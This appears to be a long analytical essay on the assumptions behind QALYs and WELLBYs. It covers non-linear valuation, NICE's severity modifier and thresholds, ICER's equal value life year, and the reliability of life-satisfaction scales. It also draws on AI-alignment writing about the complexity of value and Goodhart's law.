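Suppose the value of a year rises with the square root of its quality. Moving from 0.2 to 0.4 then adds 0.19, while moving from 0.8 to 1 adds 0.11. Extending life in poor health also becomes more valuable. An extra year at 0.25 counts as 0.5, and a year for the disabled patient with a weight of 0.6 counts as 0.77. She still gains less from ten more years than a healthy patient does, but the gap is smaller. Uncertain treatments become less attractive. An even chance of 0.36 or 1 has an average quality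 of 0.68, but it is worth the same as 0.64 for certain.

Whether the curve makes sense depends on what the original number measures. If 0.25 comes from a time trade-off, respondents found ten years in that state as good as two and a half healthy ones. Counting each year as 0.5 would make the ten years as good as five healthy ones, which contradicts their answer. Broome objected to multiplying Amanda's years by 0.71 for the same reason. The curve is easier to defend if the number describes a level of health, perhaps from a rating scale, rather than how many healthy years the person would accept in exchange. In either case, eighty years at a given quality still count for twice as much as forty.

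### What official bodies do

NICE gives extra weight to treatments for severe illness. Its severity modifier depends on how many QALYs patients lose compared with other people of the same age and sex. Absolute shortfall is the number lost, and proportional shortfall is the share lost. Both cover only the rest of the patient's life, as Wailoo (2024) explains in *A guide to calculating burden of illness for NICE Evaluations*, so NICE counts from now and not from birth. OHE, the Office of Health Economics, sets out the cut-offs:

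| Weight on each QALY gained | Proportional shortfall | Absolute shortfall |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Below 0.85 | Below 12 |
| 1.2 | 0.85 to 0.95 | 12 to 18 |
| 1.7 | At least 0.95 | At least 18 |

If the two measures give different weights, the higher one applies. Suppose a woman could normally expect 15 more QALYs but will have only 2 with current treatment. She loses 13 QALYs, or 87%, so a new treatment that gives her 3 more QALYs counts as giving her 3.6.

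The modifier drops the assumption that a QALY is worth the same whoever receives it, but the weight changes in steps. For patients who could normally expect 20 QALYs, gains are multiplied by 1.2 if they would otherwise have 2.1, and by 1.7 if they would otherwise have 1.9. Within one patient's life, the total remains linear. Someone who has a shortfall of 18 QALYs and regains all of them is credited with 30.6, and the last QALY counts as much as the first, although by then she is almost as well off as everyone else.

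NICE checks the weights by tracking their average. Papers for NICE's *Board meeting* in September 2024 report that the average had stayed close to that under an earlier rule for treatments at the end of life. NICE took this to mean that the change had not left other patients worse off, and planned an investigation if the average fell below 1.10 for two quarters in a row. A steady average keeps the scheme affordable, but it isn't evidence that a severely ill patient's QALY is worth 1.7 times as much as anyone else's. Recommendations from a public dialogue run by NICE leave open whether new research justifies further adjustments, and suggest exploring factors other than shortfall.

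A new table of quality weights can matter more than the extra weight for severity. In a 2026 consultation, NICE examined how such a table, a new value set for the five-level EQ-5D, would have affected 39 past decisions. The severity weights in those decisions averaged 1.133. The new value set lowered the median cost per QALY by 12% for cancer medicines and raised it by 59% for medicines that treated other conditions without extending life. The 59% figure rests on only 11 estimates.

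In the United States, ICER responded to the disability objection with the equal value life year. This measure gives the same quality weight to every year a treatment adds, whatever the patient's age, disability or illness (ICER, 2024). The weight is 0.851, the average for American adults (Healthcare Economist, 2023), though Nord and colleagues originally proposed 1. If two patients each gain ten years, one in full health and one at a quality weight of 0.6, both count as gaining 8.51 equal value life years. ICER also reports results in QALYs, and uses a benchmark of $100,000 to $150,000 per QALY or equal value life year.

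This removes the penalty for extending a disabled person's life, but makes the measure less consistent. ISPOR describes a method that takes the option with the fewest life years as the reference. Suppose patients live two years at 0.5 without treatment, four years at 0.5 with drug A, and four years at 0.8 with drug B. If the analysis includes no treatment, A gains 1.7 and B gains 2.3, a difference of 0.6. If it includes only the drugs, neither adds years relative to the other, and B is ahead by 1.2. Leaving out no treatment therefore doubles B's advantage over A, even though nobody was going to choose that option.

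Health years in total, which Anirban Basu and colleagues proposed in 2020, adds gains in length of life to gains in quality of life instead of multiplying the two. An extra year counts in full even if the patient is disabled, and improvements in quality count separately. The patient advocacy group PIPC cites work in which Paulden, Sampson and colleagues found logical inconsistencies in both this measure and the equal value life year. ICER's standard list of outcomes does not include health years in total.

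Of these official rules, only discounting makes further years of the same life count for less. The others address objections about who benefits or about disability.

### What the curves leave straight

A critic who rejects several linear assumptions will need to change the QALY in several ways. Discounting and powers make value non-linear in length of life, GRACE makes it non-linear in quality, and the severity modifier changes how gains to different people compare. Combining these changes also requires choices about the order of the calculation, as with the two square-root scores for a life of changing health.

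With any of these curves, the total still grows in proportion to the number of people. In the gamble that risks extinction for a 10% chance of a civilisation a hundred times larger, a curve applied to each life multiplies the value of every life by the same factor, so the risky option still has ten times the expected value of the safe one. Only a curve applied to the whole total could reverse that ranking, and then the value of helping someone would again depend on lives in distant galaxies.

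Applying a concave function to each person's life years can even make matters worse if the total counts people who would not otherwise exist. If the function is a square root, a hundred people who each live eighty healthy years have a total of 894, while 8,000 people who each live one healthy year have a total of 8,000, even though both groups live the same number of years. Someone maximising this total would prefer many people who die in infancy to fewer who grow old. The function is a reasonable way to share years among patients who already exist, but it rewards dividing those years into more, shorter lives when the choice also affects who exists.

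A non-linear QALY also loses much of what makes QALYs convenient. The value of an operation that gains 3 QALYs would depend on how long the patient has lived or will live. The values of separate treatments could also no longer be added together. If two treatments would each give a dying patient ten years, and twenty together, then under a square-root curve each is worth √10, or 3.16, by itself, but the pair is worth only √20, or 4.47.

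Hansen and colleagues suggest that analysts who use a power function could test a reasonable range of exponents. A committee can do this and discuss the cases where the answers differ. But someone who wants a quantity to maximise has to choose one exponent and one starting point, and accept whatever they imply for cases nobody tested.

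## Can the quality weight take in everything that matters?

A defender of QALYs can keep the formula linear and give a lower quality weight to any years that seem to be worth less. This reply works against almost any objection, including sound ones.

### A weight to fit any values

Take any view about how good different lives are, as long as it gives each life a number, *U*. If the life lasts *T* years, define its weight as

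w = U ÷ T

Therefore U = w × T, and the value of every life is its length multiplied by its quality weight, whatever the original view was.

Suppose a critic thinks that value rises with the square root of healthy years. Eighty healthy years then have a value of 8.94, and forty have a value of 6.32. Dividing by length gives each year a weight of 0.112 in the long life and 0.158 in the short one. If we multiply these weights by the years, we get the critic's values back as QALY totals. We could use the same method to express a life's value as a weighted total of anything else in it, such as meals, so the method doesn't show that value is proportional to healthy years.

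The method fails only if there is no *U* to divide or no *T* to divide it by. Parfit's view that some lives are neither better nor worse than each other, nor equally good, does not give each life a number, so there is no *U*. If something has value where nobody is alive, there are no years to weight.

So the claim that value is years times quality rules out almost nothing until someone limits what the quality weight may depend on. Health economists do limit it. Under the UK table, anyone with the profile 11122 gets a weight of 0.725, whatever their age, history or prospects. Because of this limit, the experiments that compared ten years with thirty could count against the formula. Each time a defender lets the weight depend on something more, the formula fits more of our values, but it rules out less and becomes harder to use.

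| The weight depends on | Measurement | Adding up years | Comparing people | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Health that year | A questionnaire and a published table | Each year stands alone | One table for everyone | Wide on what bad health is, less so on how bad |
| All wellbeing that year | Longer questionnaires or ratings of life satisfaction | Each year stands alone | People may use the scale differently | Limited, since theories of wellbeing differ |
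| The whole life | A history and a forecast for each person | One year can change the weight of others | Different aims have no common scale | Slight |
| Other people and the world | A value for everything affected | One person's weight depends on everyone else | One person's weight contains another's good | No wider than agreement on ethics itself |

### Health alone

A man who lives for eighty years in perfect health, but is never allowed to leave a comfortable building, has 80 QALYs. A woman who lives for eighty years in freedom with a chronic illness weighted at 0.85 has 68. By this measure his life is better than hers by twelve years of full health, yet few people would prefer it.

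Confinement would often show up in the EQ-5D as anxiety or as a problem with usual activities. But a man confined since birth may not be anxious, and his usual activities are whatever he usually does. If a harmless drug kept a more restless prisoner calm, he too would score 80, and most of us would still think he had lost something.

Less extreme lives raise the same problem. *Individual utilities of life satisfaction reveal inequality aversion unrelated to political alignment* (Cooper, Fredrich and colleagues, 2025) asked a UK sample of 300 to rate the life satisfaction of several imaginary people. Two of these people had no health problems but differed in things like work and friendship. Their median ratings were 10 and 6 out of 10, yet both could have a QALY weight of 1.

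Ignoring such differences lets analysts look up a weight, but even small additions to the questionnaire put this at risk. Researchers have sometimes added a question about sleep or vision for patients whose condition affects it, but the extra question changes how respondents value the other dimensions. The results are then hard to compare with those from the standard questionnaire.

The HALY+, a proposal from the effective altruism community, would widen the weight a little further. Its name comes from "health-adjusted life year", a collective term for QALYs and DALYs. The weight would reflect some consequences besides health, rely on better-informed judgements than the public's, or both. Better information would correct mistakes about what an illness is like, but it would not help the prisoner, because even a perfectly informed respondent can't take account of confinement if the description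 she reads mentions only health. Including consequences besides health could help him, but someone would have to decide which ones to include. If freedom of movement belongs in the weight, friendship and interesting work seem to belong there too.

### Everything that makes a year good

The EQ Health and Wellbeing instrument (EQ-HWB) is a questionnaire that goes further by covering both health and wellbeing. Cooper and colleagues describe a 2023 study by Mukuria and others, who valued the states on its short form using time trade-offs and choices between different components. Respondents rated some states as worse than being dead, so the results can still be placed on the QALY scale, where zero means being dead. If such a questionnaire covers loneliness, a healthy but lonely woman of ninety no longer has to get a weight of 1. But anything the questions leave out still has no effect on the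 weight, and somebody has to decide how much loneliness is as bad as a given amount of pain.

The wellbeing-adjusted life year, or WELLBY, avoids a list of this kind by using people's overall ratings of their lives. In the UK's official surveys, people rate their life satisfaction from 0 ("not at all") to 10 ("completely") (HM Treasury, *Wellbeing Guidance for Appraisal*, 2021). A WELLBY is one point on this scale for one person for one year. If a programme raises the life satisfaction of 100 people by half a point for two years, it gains 100 WELLBYs. A briefing from CEP, a research centre at the London School of Economics, gives the official value of a WELLBY as £15,920 in 2024 prices, so these gains would be worth about £1.6 million.

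British officials can use this figure when appraising policies. The OECD's *The WELLBY well-being valuation method in the United Kingdom* explains that they first need reasonably robust estimates of a policy's causal effect on people's wellbeing, which they then convert into WELLBYs. According to Westminster Brief's *Green Book Wellbeing Guidance* (2026), the Chancellor, Rachel Reeves, told Parliament in June 2026 that a February update to the Treasury's appraisal manual had reaffirmed the importance of wellbeing.

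Life satisfaction can reflect a dull job, a bereavement or a happy marriage, each in proportion to how much it affects the person's own judgement of their life. Confinement therefore lowers the prisoner's total only if it makes him less satisfied. If he rates his life at 3 throughout and the free woman rates hers at 7, he has 240 points over eighty years and she has 560. But if he has never known anything else and rates his life at 8, he has 640 and again has the higher total.

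The survey question also has gaps that the QALY scale does not. CEP notes that there has been no parallel measure for children. And zero means "not at all satisfied", which need not be as bad as being dead. In a pilot study of 128 people, the Happier Lives Institute's *Can we trust wellbeing surveys?* asked where on the scale respondents would be indifferent between being alive and being dead, and the mean answer was 1.3. Respondents placed the point of being neither satisfied nor dissatisfied at a mean of 5.3, which someone might also take as the point where life stops being good.

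The choice between these zeros can determine whether lengthening lives or improving them scores higher. Suppose one programme gives a person ten more years at a satisfaction of 6, and another raises someone else's satisfaction from 5 to 6 for ten years. The second programme gains 10 WELLBYs wherever zero is set. The first gains 47 if zero is set at 1.3, but only 7 if it is set at 5.3.

### Are the steps on the scale equal?

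Adding up WELLBYs assumes that a rise from 3 to 4 is worth the same as a rise from 8 to 9. In The Unjournal's workshop briefing *Linear WELLBYs for Comparing Interventions* (2026), David Reinstein calls this the least plausible and most important of the assumptions behind such comparisons. But *A Happy Probability* (2024) reviews the evidence and concludes that any departures from this assumption are too small to change most practical conclusions. The Happier Lives Institute also found tentative support for roughly equal steps in a small sample.

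Kaiser and Lepinteur (2026), in *Measuring the Unmeasurable?*, tested the assumption more directly. They asked 1,127 people in the UK and the US to rate their life satisfaction, then to place the eleven possible answers along a line so that the gaps matched how they had understood the scale. The researchers scored each person from 0 (all steps equal) to 1 (a single step covering the whole scale). Among people who passed checks on attention and understanding, the average was 0.174 after adjustments for effort and for people who had intended equal steps. About 36% said they had intended equal steps, and very few scored above 0.5.

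Kaiser and Lepinteur describe this non-linearity as mild, but steps can differ greatly in size even when the score is low. If five of the ten steps are each three times as large as the other five, the score is only 0.167. Someone who climbs a large step then gains three times as much as someone who climbs a small one, although each gain counts as one WELLBY a year. The pattern of uneven steps differs from person to person, so the errors may partly cancel out in a large group, but they probably don't disappear. When the researchers compared people's ratings of their own height and weight with the true figures, the average spacing of the answers still gave scores between 0.14 and 0.24.

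To test how much this matters, Kaiser and Lepinteur reproduced the results of 73 economics papers on wellbeing and varied the spacing of the scale. An average degree of unevenness could reverse the sign of about a quarter of all the estimates, but of almost none of the main statistically significant results. Effect sizes were much less robust. In US survey data, assuming equal steps, it would take about $226,000 a year to offset the loss of satisfaction associated with unemployment. With plausible unequal steps, the figure could be anywhere from $186,000 to $312,000.

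The 2024 review's optimistic conclusion is therefore better supported for whether something improves people's lives than for how much it improves them. A WELLBY total depends on the size of the improvement, because it has to compare a small benefit to many people with a large benefit to a few.

Even if people see the steps as equal, they may not value them equally. Cooper and colleagues asked participants to choose between a certain life situation and a gamble on a better or a worse one. Acting as policymakers, participants also chose between a society where everyone was equally satisfied and one where some did better and others worse. Excluding gambles that involved death, 79% disliked risk to themselves and 87% disliked inequality in society. Average life satisfaction in the UK was 7.45, but the estimates imply that half the participants would rather have everyone at about 5.7 than keep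 the actual spread.

That figure depends on how people treat very small probabilities. When the researchers adjusted for the usual tendency to exaggerate them, the average satisfaction that people would give up for equality fell from almost 1.8 points to no more than about 0.7. And as with Amanda, disliking a gamble does not show that further satisfaction does a person less good. But the original objection clearly applies to wellbeing as well as health, because people who doubted that value rises in a straight line with QALYs can have the same doubt about points of satisfaction.

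### Who should judge?

Sighted people rate blindness as worse than blind people do, and other conditions show a similar pattern. The choice of respondents can change the weights a lot, as the gap between the Swedish and UK values for the worst EQ-5D state showed.

The case for asking the public is that they pay for the health service and may need it themselves. Most also know what life is like without the condition. But someone who imagines going blind probably thinks of the terrible first weeks rather than an ordinary day ten years later. The interview makes this worse by directing her attention to the one thing that would change.

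Blind people know what their ordinary days are like, but their ratings may still need interpreting. Three blind women might each rate their lives 7. The first does so because she has learned braille, found work she likes and made new friends, and the second because she has stopped hoping to work. The third feels worse than she used to, but has changed what she means by 7. The first woman's answer corrects the public's mistake, the second's may understate what she has lost, and the third's is misleading about how she feels.

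Some researchers would keep the standard descriptions of health but set each weight by how people in that state say they feel, rather than by preferences. This would stop the public's fears from affecting the weights. It would also assume, without argument, the philosophical claim that a year is good to the extent that it feels good. A variant of the WELLBY lets people say how much each level of wellbeing is worth to them, which brings preferences back in. Researchers can't choose between these methods by collecting more survey data, because the disagreement is about what the data should measure.

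### The whole life

The weight for a year could also depend on the years before and after it, so that it reflects whether a life improves or declines, or whether an early struggle leads to something worthwhile. Healthy-years equivalents already do this for health, but this weight would cover everything that matters to the person.

Suppose a novelist has spent twenty years on a book at a quality weight of 0.6, which comes to 12 QALYs, and is about to die with it unfinished. A treatment would give her one more year at the same quality, and she would use it to finish the book. If we think finishing makes the twenty years of work more worthwhile, we might raise their weight to 0.7. The treatment then gains 2 QALYs from years already over and 0.6 from the new one. If it seems odd to improve the past, we could put the whole gain in the final year, but that year would then have a weight of 2.6,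 when full health has a weight of 1.

Both methods give the right total for someone with these values, but neither weight describes what a year was like. In a clinical trial with a thousand patients, an analyst would also need to know each patient's life history.

Comparing people also becomes harder. The novelist may think an unfinished book makes her life a failure, while her brother thinks a quiet life with no achievements is best. If each of them sets their own weights, their totals measure different things, but if a panel sets the weights, at least one of them will be judged by somebody else's idea of a good life.

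### Other people and the world

Existing weights already include some effects on other people, though nobody planned this. Respondents in a time trade-off often think about their families. Suppose a mother's illness lowers her own quality of life by 0.2 a year and her son's by 0.1. Respondents who have children in mind may lower her weight by 0.3. If an analyst then adds the son's loss, the total falls by 0.4, although the family has lost only 0.3. To avoid counting the son's loss twice, the analyst would need to know what every respondent was thinking about.

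Some things may have value without making anyone's life better. A wellbeing measure can count a forest's benefits to the people who enjoy it, and HM Treasury cites evidence that experiencing nature reduces stress. But many people think a remote forest would be worth preserving even if nobody ever visited it or knew it was there.

We can2 include the forest's value in the quality weight. Suppose its survival for a year is worth 800 million QALYs and there are 8 billion people. Adding 0.1 to everyone's weight gives the correct total. But then a shepherd on another continent counts as having a better quality of life because of a forest he has never heard of. If one more person is born, the formula adds another 0.1 for the same forest, unless we lower everyone else's weight slightly to compensate. And if humanity died out, the forest would count for nothing, because there would be no life years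 left to multiply, while people who value nature for its own sake believe it would still have value.

Rights create a different problem. Suppose doctors could secretly kill a healthy man who would otherwise live another forty years, and use his organs to give five patients twenty years each in full health. The total rises by 60 QALYs, and because nobody finds out, nobody else's wellbeing falls. Most people would still say the doctors must not do it.

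We could subtract 1,000 QALYs for every such killing. Maximising the total would then rule out this killing, but it would require the doctors to kill the man if that prevented two similar killings elsewhere. People who believe in rights usually reject that too, since they think each of us has a duty not to kill rather than a duty to minimise killings. We could build this into the weights only by making a killing count for more in the killer's total than in other people's. Each person would then have a different total to maximise, and a society would no longer have a single target.

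It seems more sensible to keep rights and the natural world out of the weight and consider them separately, as Broome does with fairness. QALYs can then still measure how good people's lives are. But anyone who accepts this can no longer claim that the total includes everything that matters.

### Simple or complete

In an online discussion about how an AI system might learn human values, one participant defended life expectancy, adjusted for disability or quality, as a rough goal. The participant argued that it captures quite well which societies are good to be born in. Another objected that many things could make lives longer but less good. A quality adjustment could exclude all of them only if it covered everything that makes things good, and defining such an adjustment would be no easier than the original problem.

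*Complexity of value*, an article on the AI alignment website Arbital, argues that the whole of goodness has no short definition. The dilemma would be less serious if it had one. According to the article, if someone had to write down a complete goal for an AI system that would receive no further guidance from people, any goal simple enough to write down would almost certainly have unacceptable results.

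Arbital begins with the philosopher William Frankena's list of things that people value for their own sake. It includes health and pleasure, but also knowledge, beauty, friendship, freedom, adventure and a just distribution of goods. The list would be shorter if some items, such as freedom, mattered only because they make people happy. In ordinary life, a little more freedom often does make people happier. But someone with unlimited power who wanted only happiness wouldn't need to give people freedom, since he could set a large number of brains to maximum happiness. If we would reject that outcome, we don't value freedom only as a means to happiness.

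The thesis combines three claims. The first is that our values contain many independent facts. If we asked an AI system to produce worthwhile happiness, it might propose a brain with a wire in its pleasure centre and, after we objected, a person in a perfect simulation. We would then have to explain that relationships should be real, and after that what makes a real relationship good. The second claim is that no simple principle generates all these facts. The third is that value is fragile, so a definition with 95% of the right content might produce none of the value. Arbital's example is a definition that covers every aspect of a good life except that somebody must be conscious to experience it.

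The evidence for the second claim is the weakest. Arbital points out that most long strings of data have no shorter description, but our values are not a random string, and a few physical laws explain a vast variety of events. The article concedes that nobody can refute every proposed simplification in advance. A philosopher who thinks that only pleasure matters can also accept the brains at maximum happiness and deny that anything is missing. Most people will disagree with her, so Frankena's list still holds for them.

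The essay *Fake Utility Functions* offers a test for the claim that one simple goal covers everything. Its example is a person who wants a machine to maximise complexity and promises that it would encourage mothers to love their children because such relationships are complex. If complexity were what he really valued, he would have to say that a mother's love matters only because it adds complexity. Similarly, someone might say that QALYs already protect freedom because prisoners become ill and die early, but she would then have to accept lifelong confinement if it made people healthier. The essay also warns that a superintelligent machine that wanted everything we want for ourselves, except control over our own lives, could bring about a fate worse than death.

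None of this counts against multiplying years by quality. Someone can believe that value is very complex and still think it is proportional to time, with all the complexity in the weight. But if the thesis is right, a defender who promises that a better weight will answer every objection is promising a weight that captures all of that complexity.

### What an unfinished weight can do

The participant who proposed life expectancy replied that he would rather have an approximate starting point than give up. Without some agreed measures, he said, people would argue endlessly about whether a fall in income matters more than a fall in suicides. This is a better defence than the claim that the weight can include everything, and the example of the prisoner shows how this defence might work.

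Nobody knows the correct weight for a year of healthy confinement, but eighty such years are better than the free woman's 68 QALYs only if the weight is above 68 ÷ 80, or 0.85. We can therefore ask whether a year of confinement in perfect health is at least as good as a free year with her illness. Most people can answer that without an exact figure. If they put the weight between 0.3 and 0.7, the prisoner's life comes to between 24 and 56 QALYs, so the free woman's life is better.

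The prisoner's eighty years are equal in value to forty years of freedom in full health if each of his years has a weight of 0.5. That weight is inside the range, so the calculation doesn't settle which life is better. But it lets two people who disagree discuss whether confinement takes away half the value of a healthy year, rather than argue about longevity in general. They may find that they disagree only about a fact, such as how lonely the prisoner would be.

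Used this way, the formula doesn't need a weight that includes everything, as long as people remember what they have left out. It assumes that a year of confinement has the same weight in a short life as in a long one, and anyone who doubts that would need a separate range for each length. It also produces an incomplete ranking. Maximising a total would require replacing the range with a single number, and the forty free years would win at 0.45 but lose at 0.55.

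A reader's comment on Arbital's article suggests why people might prefer to keep the range. The commenter argues that it hardly matters how simple our values are, because we aren't sure enough of any definition to commit to it irrevocably. He thinks that even if everyone were certain they wanted only diamonds, we would not be ready to commit permanently to a precise specification. A health service, by contrast, can publish a new table if it discovers a mistake in its weights.

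## Is a measure that works for small choices safe to maximise?

Most of a health service's decisions change a patient's life by months or a few years, and almost any smooth curve looks straight over so short a range. A linear measure can therefore be nearly right for the choices people now use it for but badly wrong for larger ones.

### How far the straight line holds

Suppose the value of a life is the square root of its healthy years, and a healthy woman will live to 70. If we value extra years using the straight line tangent to the square-root curve at 70, the answer is always too high, but the size of the error varies enormously with the number of years added.

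| Extra years | Gain on the line | Gain on the curve | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0598 | 0.0595 | 0.4% |
| 10 | 0.60 | 0.58 | 3.5% |
| 70 | 4.18 | 3.47 | 21% |
| 700 | 41.8 | 19.4 | 116% |

In general, if a life of *T* years becomes *h* years longer, the gain on the line is the true gain multiplied by

(1 + √(1 + h/T)) ÷ 2

so the error depends only on how large the change is compared with the life. Someone valuing a cancer drug can safely ignore it. Someone deciding whether to pursue a technology that would let people live to 770 would think it more than twice as valuable as it is.

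Small steps can also add up to a large one. If a society lengthened lives one year at a time until people lived to 770, and kept using the slope at 70, it would overstate the whole gain by the same 116%. Recalculating the slope after every step would cut the total error to about 0.1%. The approximation is therefore safe for people who keep updating the slope as lives lengthen.

This argument doesn't justify using the same line for everyone. On the square-root curve, an extra year is worth about 1.85 times as much to someone who would otherwise die at 20 as to someone who would otherwise die at 70, but a QALY total counts the two years equally. The argument also requires the curve to be smooth, and it wasn't for the novelist who needed one more year to finish her book, because that year decided whether twenty years of work produced a finished book.

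### Goodhart's law

If every extra healthy year adds some value, the longest healthy life is the best one, whether value is proportional to the number of years or to its square root. Someone who could simply choose the longest healthy life would therefore make no mistake by doing so. A measure that leaves out something valuable is more dangerous to maximise, because a higher score can then mean a worse life.

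Under Goodhart's law, a measure stops being a good measure once people make it their target. In the online discussion of life expectancy as a rough goal for an AI system, the critic appealed to this law, agreeing that people now live longer in better societies but arguing that this is only because good things tend to go together. That link can break once someone tries to raise life expectancy directly.

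A ministry whose only aim was to raise life expectancy might start with clean water and vaccination, which improve life in other ways too. Once everyone had those, it might ban motorcycles and mountaineering, then alcohol, and eventually decide who may live with whom, because loneliness and bad marriages shorten lives. Its aim and competence would be the same as before, but it would have run out of easy ways to lengthen life that also make it better. Weighting life years by quality would rule out only those later policies whose harm the weight measured.

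### Correlation or the worst case?

The defender of life expectancy answered that some simple measure must be the best available. Of all measures below a given level of complexity, one correlates most closely with true value, even if nobody can calculate it. He accepted that this measure might be too crude to give to a powerful machine, but thought it would still help people compare societies.

The critic replied that correlation is not a useful test. How well two quantities correlate depends on how often each kind of outcome occurs, and a list of possible outcomes doesn't include frequencies. The critic suggested taking the outcomes that the simple measure ranks highest and checking how bad the worst of them is.

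A measure can correlate closely with true value and still be unsafe to maximise. Suppose a government can choose among 1,001 policies. For 1,000 of them, healthy years per person are spread evenly from 60 to 80, and the true value of each policy equals its number of years. The remaining policy is lifelong confinement, which gives people 90 healthy years but has a true value of only 40. Across all 1,001 policies, the correlation between healthy years and true value is about 0.96, but a government that maximises healthy years will choose confinement, which has the lowest true value.

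A cruder measure could pass the better half of the ordinary policies and fail everything else, including confinement. Its correlation with true value would be lower, at about 0.86, but the worst policy it passed would have a value of about 70.

The critic's test is clearly better for choosing a policy. Correlation is a reasonable guide for someone who only wants to describe how societies are doing. But the critic also saw that anyone who could calculate the worst case would already know the true value and might as well use that instead. We can calculate the worst case in our example only because we stipulated the true values.

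In practice, people can get much of the benefit by checking which option a measure ranks highest before they act on it, because they don't need a complete theory of value to see that something is wrong with locking everybody up.

### Better than what people do now

A crude measure can still improve on what people would otherwise do, as the online contributor who proposed total QALYs for total utilitarians argued. Another contributor replied that people who optimise an oversimplified scheme don't get what they want, and that the proposal risked the same mistake people fear from a badly designed AI system.

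Each may be right about different situations. Suppose a donor chooses charities by how moving their appeals are. Her present charity produces 25 QALYs for every £100,000, and another would produce 1,000. If QALYs misstate the benefit by at most a factor of three in either direction, the true figures could be as high as 75 for her present charity and as low as 333 for the other, so she should still switch. If the other charity produced only 100 QALYs, its true figure could be as low as 33, and the same error could reverse the ranking.

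The defence therefore works when the options differ by more than the measure's possible error. This is most likely when the donor chooses among existing programmes that people designed to help patients, not to score well. It also helps if she is a small donor, because when she moves her £100,000, other people still pay for schools, courts, parks and other goods that QALYs leave out. If every donor and government chose by the same QALY total, nobody would pay for those goods, and charities would start to design their programmes around that total.

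The contributor also thought that people with unusual values have less reason to worry about oversimplifying, because current practice serves them so badly. By the same reasoning, someone whose values are close to most donors' has less to gain from switching to a crude total.

### How a health agency limits its measure

NICE evaluates treatments that someone has already developed and compares them with what the health service already offers, so it never considers a policy like confinement. Since the spring of 2026 it has used a threshold of £25,000 to £35,000 per QALY. The government chose this range, and independent committees apply it (NICE, 2026). NICE evaluates around 70 medicines a year and recommends 91% of them. It expects the higher threshold to add only three to five approvals a year.

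A treatment can pass this test and still be too large a change. Suppose a drug costs £15,000 more per patient than current care and gains half a QALY, or £30,000 per QALY. If 10,000 patients need it each year, it adds £150 million a year to costs. NICE's manual, updated in March 2026, has a separate test for medicines likely to add more than £40 million to costs in any of their first three years. NHS England offers to negotiate with the company, and if the cost stays above the limit, NHS England can ask for longer than the usual three months to fund the drug. It must propose a way to phase in the funding, and the extension normally lasts no more than three years.

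The cost per QALY is the same for ten patients as for 10,000. But a health service has to take £150 million from its other work, and the more it takes, the more valuable the care it gives up. A threshold is a price for small changes in spending, and the budget test gives managers time to adjust to larger ones.

Committees can also depart from the figure. In a consultation draft of the manual, NICE tells them to consider the factors they believe most appropriate for each evaluation, and not to recommend treatments whose benefits are unproven. Where QALY assumptions such as constant proportional trade-off are inappropriate, NICE asks for evidence of this, and committees may consider non-standard analyses. A company could therefore argue that its patients would welcome six months in a very bad state but not ten years. NICE's *Our principles* commits the agency to explaining any departure from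 its methods and to a process that people can contest.

Maximising health is only part of what NICE claims to do. *NICE and Fair?* (Charlton, 2019) describes two ethical frameworks that NICE uses to justify its recommendations, one concerned with fair procedure and the other with getting the most from limited resources.

Drug companies have a reason to present whichever analysis makes their product look best, a mild case of Goodhart's law, but outside assessors review the evidence. The ABPI's *Reviewing implementation in practice of the NICE Health Technology Evaluation Manual* (2025) reports that the committee's cost per QALY was closer to the assessors' estimate in 55% of cases in 2023–2024 and 70% in 2024–2025. The ABPI is the companies' trade body and has an interest in higher prices, but its figures suggest that committees do not simply accept a favourable estimate.

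These safeguards are better at stopping an absurd decision than at correcting a steady bias. Until 2026, NICE used quality weights based on data from the early 1990s. It consulted the public on new weights in April and May (NICE, 2026) and had adopted them by August (Lamb, 2026, *NICE has updated how it values quality of life*). A committee could examine every treatment carefully and still undervalue or overvalue a whole group of them, because the error was in the weights that all the evaluations shared. Whichever set of weights is more accurate, the other gives wrong answers in small, ordinary decisions.

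The price of a QALY can also change for reasons unrelated to patients. The UK government's *NHS patients and British businesses to benefit from historic changes* (2026) links the higher threshold to a trade agreement that exempts British drug exports from American tariffs for at least three years.

### Policies computed to maximise QALYs

Some researchers use a computer program to search for the policy with the highest expected total of QALYs. *A Markov Decision Process Model to Guide Treatment of Abdominal Aortic Aneurysms* (2016) explains that a policy can be optimal only with respect to a stated measure.

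Burnside, Chhatwal and Alagoz (2012), in *What Is the Optimal Threshold at Which to Recommend Breast Biopsy?*, asked how likely cancer must be before a radiologist should recommend a biopsy. The usual threshold was 2%. Each year, their model estimates a woman's risk of cancer from her mammogram and other facts about her, and the radiologist recommends either a biopsy or another mammogram in a year. She gains one year for each year she survives and half a year for the year in which she dies. A biopsy subtracts two weeks at age 40, and this deduction rises steadily to four weeks at 100. If the biopsy finds cancer, the model adds her life expectancy after treatment. It then finds the better choice for every age and level of risk.

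The best threshold was 2% for women between 42 and 75, 1% for younger women and 3% to 5% for older ones. Maximising QALYs therefore largely confirmed existing practice. The program could choose between only two actions each year, which left little opportunity for a strange result.

The linear assumptions still affect the answer. Among women with a 2% risk, there are 50 biopsies for every cancer found. If each woman loses two weeks to her biopsy, they lose 100 weeks in total, so as a rough guide, finding one cancer a year earlier must gain 100 weeks on average to make up for this. That average may consist of a few women who gain decades and many who gain nothing.

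Burnside and colleagues assume that everyone is risk neutral. Suppose instead that a woman maximises the expected square root of her remaining years, and that by waiting she risks dying in five years instead of forty. That loss is nearly 1.5 times as bad for her as a linear measure implies, so she would want the biopsy at a risk of about 1.4%. Although the average change in her remaining years is small, she loses 35 years if she dies early.

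When the researchers varied their assumptions, age and the penalty for a biopsy had the largest effects on the threshold. They left out any loss of quality from cancer and its treatment, so apart from the biopsy penalty, their QALYs are years of survival. The review *Operational research techniques applied throughout cancer care services* describes a related model that also allowed follow-up mammograms and advised fewer biopsies and follow-ups than radiologists had recommended. The radiologists may have been too cautious, or they may have known something that the model left out.

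A program can also maximise the right total using the wrong facts. *Robust POMDP Framework for Lung Cancer Screening Problems* (Li, Toumazis and Xiang, 2026) addresses this problem in a model for deciding each year, from age 50, whether a smoker should have a lung scan. The standard version relies on one estimate of how cancer develops. The robust version uses a range of estimates around it and chooses the policy with the best worst-case result.

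They tested both versions in 300 simulated variations of the disease. For heavy smokers, the most successful cautious policy gained 0.039 QALYs per woman and 0.049 per man, or roughly two weeks and two and a half weeks. Even more cautious policies gained less. Among 100,000 men, the most successful cautious policy led to about 12 fewer deaths from lung cancer and about 5,700 more false alarms. Compared with the standard policy, a much less cautious one led to nine more deaths and about 2,000 fewer false alarms, but also slightly higher average QALYs. The QALY totals alone would therefore show both policies as improvements, although one reduced deaths and the other increased them.

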